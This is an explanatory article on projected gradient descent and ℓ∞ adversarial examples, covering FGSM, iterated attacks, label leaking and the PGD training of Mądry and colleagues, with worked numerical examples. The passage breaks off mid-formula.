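# Projected gradient descent and ℓ∞ adversarial examples in supervised and reinforcement learning

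## Classifiers, agents and small changes to their inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of a pig with faint noise added. A person still sees a pig, but an image-recognition network labels the picture an airliner. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect. The attacker computes the noise from the network itself, and since 2017 the standard method has been projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that improves the noise in many small steps. Researchers use PGD to test networks and, by training them on the images it produces, to make them harder to fool. They have since applied it to agents, which learn by trial and error to play games or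 control robots.

### From an image to a loss

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In supervised learning, a training program uses many inputs paired with their correct labels. It adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights and written together as θ, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Much of the research on PGD uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes ten scores, called logits, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

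Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every entry positive, and divides by the total, which makes the entries sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct label y:

L(θ, x, y) = −ln p(y)

*Loss Functions* (Farhadi and Pratt, 2025) gives an example with three classes and logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The last column below extends this example to each possible correct label.

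| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Loss if this label is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 | 2.04 |
| Car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 6.94 |

The prediction is "car". The loss is close to zero if the picture shows a car and 2.04 if it shows a cat. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over ten classes would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image.

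A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct label then has a probability above one half and no other class can exceed it. A loss above the logarithm of the number of classes (1.10 for three classes) guarantees a wrong prediction. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. An attacker wants to cause an error, but a tiny change to the input usually leaves the predicted label unchanged. Attacks therefore try to increase the loss, which changes smoothly with the input.

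### Two gradients of the same loss

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the loss rises as one number increases and the rest stay fixed. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights a small step against the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, to lower the loss. An attack on a trained network holds the weights fixed and moves the input along the gradient with respect to the input, ∇xL, to raise the loss. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the network layer by layer, can find either gradient with about the same amount of computation.

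The three-class example shows the difference. Suppose the picture shows a car and the classifier is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. One pixel has value 0.6, with weight 2 in the cat score, −1 in the car score and 0 in the frog score. For cross-entropy after softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. That gives 0.13 for cat and −0.13 for car. The slope with respect to the pixel is therefore 0.13 × 2 + (−0.13) × (−1), or 0.39, so an attacker would make the pixel brighter to raise the loss. The slope with respect to the pixel's weight in the car score is −0.13 × 0.6, or about −0.08, so a training step would increase that weight to lower the loss.

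Raising a pixel like this one by 0.03 adds only about 0.01 to the loss. But an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image at once, moving each in the direction that raises the loss. The sign of each number's entry in the input gradient gives that direction. The attacks in the next two sections, the single gradient-sign step and PGD, both use these signs.

### How large is a small change?

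The change added to an input is the perturbation, written δ, so that the network receives x + δ. Without a limit on δ the attacker could simply replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. The limit is usually a bound on a norm, a single number for the size of a list of numbers, and the choice of norm matters a good deal. For δ = (0.02, −0.03, 0, 0.01):

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, 0.03;
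- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0 + 0.0001), or about 0.037;
- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 0.06.

The vector (0.06, 0, 0, 0) instead puts the whole change into one entry. Its ℓ1 norm is also 0.06, but its ℓ∞ norm has doubled to 0.06. A bound on ℓ1 lets an attacker change a few pixels by a lot, while a bound on ℓ∞ limits each pixel separately. Because the ℓ∞ bound doesn't limit how many pixels change, an attacker under it will normally change nearly all of them.

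The bound is called the budget, ε. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The common CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets each colour value move by up to 8 on the original scale. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255, the maximum. Some papers leave the values unscaled and write the same budget as ε = 8. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual budget is 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, uses both budgets and explains that the literature settled on budgets small enough that the correct label should not change.

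A perturbation that is small at each pixel can still be large in total. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by the full 8/255, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. RobustBench's separate ℓ2 ranking for the same dataset limits this length to 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore move more than three times as far from the original image as an attacker in the ℓ2 ranking, as long as no number changes by more than 8/255.

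### The attacker's problem

With these pieces the attack becomes an optimisation problem. For a network with weights θ and an image x with correct label y, the attacker must

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where the last condition applies to every entry and keeps the result a valid image. All the changes that meet the conditions form the perturbation set. Because the ℓ∞ bound treats each entry separately, this set is a box: each colour value has its own interval, and any combination of choices is legal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, refer to this search as the inner maximisation, since in their method of training it sits inside a second problem, the choice of weights.

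Attackers cannot try every possible perturbation. Even with whole-number colour values, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of 3,072 entries, or roughly 10^3780 images. A fast method that always finds the exact answer is also unlikely to exist. Croce and colleagues note that computing exactly how often a classifier withstands every perturbation in such a set is NP-hard, even for single-layer networks, which in practice means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Attackers therefore use local search, starting somewhere in the box and following the input gradient uphill while staying inside.

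The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a ship. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, explains that the attacker then replaces the correct label with the chosen one and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. The box stays the same. Targeted attacks are harder because labelling the ship "truck" would be enough for an untargeted attack but not for one aiming for "dog".

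### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

Computing ∇xL requires the network's weights, which an attacker may not have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defends them as a way to test a system against the worst case. An attacker who lacks the weights can try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute network, running a white-box attack on it and feeding the resulting images to the target. This often works, because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

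Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack, and it is meaningful only for a stated perturbation set and attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Under a white-box PGD attack of seven steps with ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to 50.0%. When they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy. With the same ε and algorithm, the network's accuracy thus ranged from 50.0% to 86.0%, depending on which network was used to compute the attack.

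Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues use this definition and point out that an attack can give only an upper bound. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, because the search may have been poor. If a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 30 of those 90, the measured robust accuracy is 60% and the true figure is at most 60%.

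Testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is at least 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That paper's evaluation used only the single gradient-sign step, which missed simple perturbations like this one.

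For this reason, published figures now mostly come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 CIFAR-10 models, the most robust of which has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. That model correctly labels about 9,360 of the 10,000 unmodified test images, and AutoAttack makes it mislabel about 1,830 of those.

### Agents that act

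In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by interacting with an environment rather than from labelled images. At each time step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward, which may be zero for many steps. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Key Concepts in RL*, distinguishes the observation from the state, which is a complete description of the environment. In a video game, the state includes everything in the program's memory, while the observation may be only the picture on the screen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their game-playing agents the last four screen images in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels. This input consists of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1, which an attacker can perturb within an ℓ∞ box, as with a photograph. The perturbation changes only the observation, so it affects the game's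 state only through the agent's actions.

The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. It may name a single action, or it may give a probability for each action, much as a classifier does for labels. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now contributes 0.97 to the return. With γ = 0.5 it contributes 0.125, so the agent learns to act mostly for rewards in the next step or two.

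Many methods train a network to predict the return. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected discounted return from taking that action and then, in Huang and colleagues' definition, acting optimally. A deep Q-network, a common kind of agent, estimates a Q-value for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Other agents have a policy network and a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training.

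An attack on a classifier starts from the correct label y, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such label. Xu explains in the lecture course *Deep Learning* that supervision in reinforcement learning comes as reward, without specifying which action to take. Nobody has marked the right move for each screen of a game, so there is no y to use in the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). Huang and colleagues instead use the action to which the unperturbed policy gives the most weight, assuming that a well-trained agent is usually right. The attack then pushes the agent away from that action.

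Changing an agent's action may do little or no harm. Suppose an agent's Q-values are 5.0 for moving left, 4.9 for moving right and −3.0 for standing still. A perturbation that changes "left" to "right" lowers the agent's expected return by 0.1, while one that changes "left" to "stand still" lowers it by 8. If the attack's loss measures only the departure from "left", both perturbations count as successes.

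## The gradient-sign attack, 2013 to 2016

Two groups published gradient attacks on neural networks in 2013, and they posed the attacker's problem differently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied filters that sort items such as emails or files into legitimate and malicious. Such a filter computes a score g(x), positive for items it treats as malicious and negative for the rest. Starting from a malicious item x⁰, the attacker tries to

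minimise g(x) over x, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the item has changed and d_max is the largest change the attacker can afford. A score just below zero would already get the item through, but the defender could catch it again by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore pushed the score as low as the limit allowed. Their algorithm takes short steps of fixed length against the gradient of g, and after any step that goes beyond d_max it moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. PGD works in much the same way, with a different step and a different distance.

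Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in the file's structure. Deleting a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add them, and d was the number added. A linear classifier, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers without access to the classifier trained a substitute on 100 files and did only slightly worse. Neural networks seemed much safer because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The attack made much better progress once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files.

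Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fixed the outcome instead and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they tried to

minimise ‖r‖₂ over r, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1,

where r is the perturbation and f(x + r) is the label that the network gives to the altered image. Since the label itself gives no useful gradient, Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), in which a large constant c favours a small change and a small c favours the wrong label. They did this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, and repeated the search for different values of c.

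Szegedy et al. found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet photographs, labelled altered pictures "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two levels on the scale from 0 to 255. They also tested small networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy fell only to 51%.

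### Smallest change or fixed budget

If both searches were exact, they would give consistent results for every image. Suppose the smallest harmful changes to three images have sizes 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.03 can then cause errors on the first two but not the third. The smallest-change search gives more information because its distances determine the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget search must start again for each ε.

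The fixed budget has practical advantages, though. It needs no repeated search over c, which matters when training requires new adversarial examples at every update. It also lets the attacker go well past the decision boundary, whereas a minimal perturbation stops just across it. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that minimal perturbations computed on one network caused the other to mislabel 5.9% of the images. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

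### The best step for a linear score

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept the budget fixed, measured it in the ℓ∞ norm and replaced the search with a formula. Their derivation starts from a linear score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, which the attacker wants to raise. Adding δ to the input adds w·δ to the score. Because the ℓ∞ bound limits each entry separately, the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. The most that entry i can contribute is ε|wᵢ|, which it does when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation and the resulting shift are therefore

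δ = ε·sign(w) and w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

For w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. A step proportional to the weights, scaled to the same ε, would be (0.1, −0.05, 0.025) and would raise the score by only about 0.26. Taking the sign uses the full ε at every entry, including those with small weights.

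The loss of a neural network is not linear in its input, but a linear approximation holds over short distances:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇xL(θ, x, y).

Only the last term depends on δ, and it has the same form as w·δ, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation for the approximation is therefore

δ = ε·sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)).

This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), requires a single backpropagation. The attacker then clips any values outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. For logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss depends on one linear score, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ box exactly. For a deep network, its strength depends on how accurate the linear approximation of the loss is over the distance ε.

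### The linearity account

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same formula to explain adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If a linear score has an average absolute weight of 0.01, the attack at ε = 8/255 shifts it by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, though each entry contributes only a tiny fraction of that. If the score is the car logit minus the cat logit, lowering it by 0.96 divides the odds of car against cat by about 2.6, which turns a 60:40 preference for car into roughly 36:64. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.01 in size, they would typically move the score by 8/255 × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017.

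In general, a score with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m moves by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues had speculated that adversarial examples resemble the rational numbers, too rare for a random test to hit yet close to every image. Other researchers had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that linear behaviour with many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples, and that designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easy to train.

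The formula takes little computation, and the error rates showed that it worked. Two of the classifiers in the table are maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Confidence is the average probability that the classifier gave to its wrong answers.

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
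| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large by later standards. Goodfellow and colleagues defended 0.25 by arguing that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 ε applies to preprocessed images with a different range of values, so it is not comparable with 8/255. A logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images attacked at ε = 0.25.

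The account also offered an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact endpoint, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then the same direction should cause errors in all of them. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the logits changed almost linearly. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur in isolated pockets.

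### Objections to the account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score w·x, which the attacker has to overcome, grows with n as well. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, w·δ and w·x both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. To check this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, multiplying the number of inputs by about 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers mislabeled 2.7% of ordinary digits. Making them mislabel 99% took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these lengths are almost equal, at 0.16 and 0.155.

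They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right a weight near 1. Its score is therefore about 0 for the black class and 5,000 for the white class, with the boundary at 2,500. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 moves the score by at most about 157. To cross the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would notice.

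I think this refutes the claim that high dimension alone is enough to cause adversarial examples, but the FGSM formula still holds. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how large ε‖w‖₁ is compared with the score's distance from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when a classifier's boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, so that it lies close to the data.

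Other researchers tested whether networks are linear enough for the account to apply. Many networks are piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every linear piece along a line through the input space. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, generally more than a line in a random direction did. Gradients along this line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so a linear approximation of the loss was poor on the networks they tested. FGSM can still succeed in such cases because it works if enough of the gradient's signs remain useful.

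Some theory still supports Goodfellow and colleagues: *Feature Averaging* (2024) includes a proof that certain trained networks have adversarial examples because they are approximately linear. But researchers have not agreed on an explanation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to networks storing more features than they have neurons, which makes the features interfere with one another. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute them to the enormous variety of inputs, most of them meaningless to people, that a network confidently assigns to each class. They add that linearity doesn't easily explain why attacks with many steps work better than FGSM.

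### Many small steps

The first such attack in the ℓ∞ setting was a direct extension of FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the gradient-sign step repeatedly, with a small step size α and a fresh gradient each time:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇xL(θ, xₖ, y))).

Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues left pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255, set α to 1 and used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. For ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, two more than are needed to change a value by ε.

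Recomputing the gradient after each small step can reach a higher loss than FGSM's single step, as a made-up loss with one input shows. Let a be the change to the input, and suppose the loss changes by 6a − a², with ε = 8. The slope at a = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves in the correct direction, but it overshoots the peak and lands at a = 8, where the loss is 16 lower than at the start. Steps of size 1 climb to the peak at a = 3, where the slope is zero and the loss is 9 higher than at the start.

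The same three researchers compared the methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). At ε = 16, the network mislabelled 65% of FGSM images and 78% of images from the iterated attack. A targeted version of the iterated attack, which pushes each image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, raised the error rate to nearly 100%. The stronger attacks transferred less well. Of the FGSM images that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56% also fooled a separately trained copy. The rate was 46% for the iterated attack and 13% for the targeted version. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks fit too closely to one network's weights.

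Mądry and colleagues later described the iterated method as essentially PGD, to which they added random starting points.

### Label leaking

FGSM required little enough computation to use during training, and at first this seemed to work very well. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the losses on clean MNIST images and their FGSM versions. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although this test used the same one-step attack as the training. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

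In this kind of test on ImageNet, the attack raised a network's accuracy instead of lowering it. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches in which FGSM images replaced half of the clean ones. The network then correctly labelled 76.6% of clean test images and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single step alters the image in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified the image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but incorrectly after the corresponding attack that did not. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels, on 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far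 more errors than it prevented.

The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterated attack or one that ignored the true label, so they recommended computing the gradient for the network's predicted label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this remedy, reporting label leaking even when the attack doesn't use true labels. After one-step training, a small step along the gradient sign could lower the loss, as the long jump does in the one-input example above. On this view, training has changed the loss so that the single step fails to raise it, and the network doesn't need to detect a label hidden in the perturbation.

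For their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues trained on a one-step attack towards the least likely label, which leaked no labels but still did not make one-step training safe. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8. The one-step and iterated results come from slightly different training runs.

| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
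| One step, least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterated, least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Against the attack used in training, the network lost only about three points of accuracy. Against the iterated attacks, it did about as badly as a network with no adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, attributes most of the apparent robustness from one-step training to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points an attacker towards harmful perturbations that still exist. Later work found ways to make one-step training more reliable, but in 2016 the obvious remedy was to train on iterated examples. Kurakin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, but it took a lot of computation, reduced clean accuracy and gave them no robustness. They suspected the task might require much larger networks.

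## The PGD attack of Madry et al., 2017

Kurakin and colleagues had failed to gain robustness on ImageNet by training with an attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues gained some by training with almost the same attack on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first wrote the goal of training as a single formula, and PGD is their method for solving its inner half.

### A maximum inside a minimum

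Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered inputs small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input before it reaches the network:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the perturbation set. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the first section, and the outer minimisation is training. The attacker moves second and knows the weights, so the formula describes a white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them in 1939 and 1945. Earlier work on adversarial examples also fits the formula. FGSM, for instance, solves the inner problem after replacing the loss with a linear approximation.

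The formula sets a clear goal for a defence. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, the network labels that image correctly under every allowed perturbation. But this holds only for the true maximum, and a search may find only a lower value.

Training also requires the slope of the inner maximum with respect to the weights, which can be found using a theorem John Danskin published in 1966. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the slope equals the ordinary gradient ∇θL at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. A training program can therefore compute the attack first, then update the weights treating the perturbed image as a fixed input. Mądry and colleagues also stated that any maximiser gives a valid slope when several tie. Cevher (2023) explains in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* that this extension is false. For example, if the loss is θδ,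 with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1, the inner maximum is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a slope of 1, so training lowers θ below zero, and |θ| rises. Cevher adds that the flaw doesn't seem to matter in practice.

### The attack step by step

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps and a number of restarts. For an image x with correct label y, PGD then runs as follows.

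1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each entry of x, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1. This is the starting point x₀.
2. Compute the input gradient ∇xL(θ, xₖ, y) at the current point by backpropagation.
3. Add α·sign(∇xL(θ, xₖ, y)) to xₖ.
4. Clip each entry to within ε of its original value in x.
5. Clip each entry to the range from 0 to 1. The result is xₖ₊₁.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
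7. Repeat the whole procedure from new random starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. When the purpose is to measure robust accuracy, an image counts as broken if any of the runs ends in a wrong label.

Steps 2 to 6 are the iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues, so only the random start and the restarts are new. The method raises the loss, but it is called "descent" because Mądry and colleagues describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

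PGD takes far more computation than FGSM. Each step requires a backpropagation, so 100 steps from each of 20 starting points require 2,000 gradients per image. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 require 20 million gradients, compared with 10,000 for FGSM.

### Why the projection is a clip

Projecting a point onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in the set. The perturbation set is a box, so each entry of the image has its own interval, and the squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per entry. The projection can therefore be computed one entry at a time. An entry inside its interval stays the same, and any other entry moves to the nearer endpoint.

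In the first section's example, a colour value of 250 could move between 242 and 255. If it has reached 254 and α is 2 on the same scale, the next upward step gives 256, and clipping returns it to 255. Steps 4 and 5 together clip the value to this interval, and their order does not matter because the original value is itself valid. An ℓ2 bound would need a different projection, which shrinks the entire perturbation by a common factor.

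### Why the step uses the sign

The argument for FGSM also applies to each step of PGD, with α in place of ε. To a linear approximation, the sign step is therefore the best move that changes no entry by more than α. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation for minimisation and notes that an entry with zero slope can take any value in its range without affecting the result. If the limit were on the ℓ2 length of the move instead, the best direction would be the gradient itself.

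This property still holds after clipping. Moves of size at most α form a small box around the current point, and the perturbation set is a larger box. For each entry, the clipped sign step gives the best value that lies in both boxes.

### Step size and number of steps

PGD must take enough steps to cross the box. A random start may put an entry near one edge when the loss is highest at the other, almost 2ε away. The number of steps times α should therefore be at least 2ε, and preferably more, because the gradient's signs can change along the way. Smaller steps follow the loss more closely but require computing more gradients.

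The number and size of PGD steps vary considerably between papers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 on small pictures of clothing. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) used ten steps of ε/10 on ImageNet. The last column below gives the greatest distance that an entry can move.

| Source | Dataset | ε | α | Steps | Maximum travel |
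| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Tao and colleagues | ImageNet | 8/255 | ε/10 | 10 | ε |

With the settings of Tao and colleagues, an entry that starts at the wrong edge can reach only the centre. This may be why PGD did slightly worse in their experiment than the same attack started from the original image. PGD fooled a ResNet-34 on 98.7% of 1,000 images, compared with 99.6% without the random start.

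Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist PGD, but running the attack for more steps or from more starting points fooled it on more images. With one starting point, the network's accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps and 91.8% under 100 steps. With 20 starting points, it was 90.4% under 40 steps and 89.3% under 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, they found no settings that made the attack much stronger than it was with 20 steps.

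### An example with two variables

A made-up loss with two inputs shows how PGD can beat FGSM and how it can fail. Let u and v be the changes to the two inputs, each between −0.3 and 0.3, and let

L(u, v) = u + 2v − 8uv.

The slope of the loss is 1 − 8v in u and 2 − 8u in v. At the centre, which is the unaltered input, the loss is 0 and both slopes are positive. FGSM therefore moves to (0.3, 0.3), where the loss is 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.72 = 0.18.

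PGD with α = 0.1, started from the centre for comparison, takes the following path.

| Step | (u, v) | Loss | Sign of slope in u | Sign of slope in v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | + | + |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 | + | + |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | − | + |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.46 | − | + |
| 4 | (0, 0.3) | 0.60 | − | + |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.74 | − | + |
| 6 | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.88 | − | + |
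| 7 | (−0.3, 0.3) | 1.02 | − | + |

The slope in u changes sign once v exceeds 0.125. FGSM misses this change because it computes the gradient only at the centre, whereas PGD reverses direction in u after its second step. From step 4 onwards, the sign step would take v to 0.4, and the clip returns it to 0.3. After step 7, both slopes point out of the box, so the search stops, having found the true maximum. The loss is linear in each variable separately, so its highest value must lie at a corner, and the other three corners have lower losses of 0.18, 0.42 and −1.62.

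A run that starts at (0.28, −0.10) ends at a different corner. The slopes at the start are 1.8 in u and −0.24 in v, so the first step goes to (0.3, −0.2) after clipping, and the second to (0.3, −0.3). The loss there is 0.42, and both slopes again point out of the box. Any small move back into the box lowers the loss, so a search that only increases the loss can't leave. If the network made an error only at losses above 0.5, this run would fail even though an adversarial example exists at the opposite corner.

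Restarts help because most starting points lead to the better corner. With very small steps, only the starting points with v below u − 0.125 lead to the worse corner, and they make up about 31% of the square. Five independent random starts would all end at the worse corner only 0.3% of the time.

### Textbook gradient ascent

In the optimisation literature, the projected gradient method moves along the gradient itself:

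xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + αₖ·∇xL(θ, xₖ, y)),

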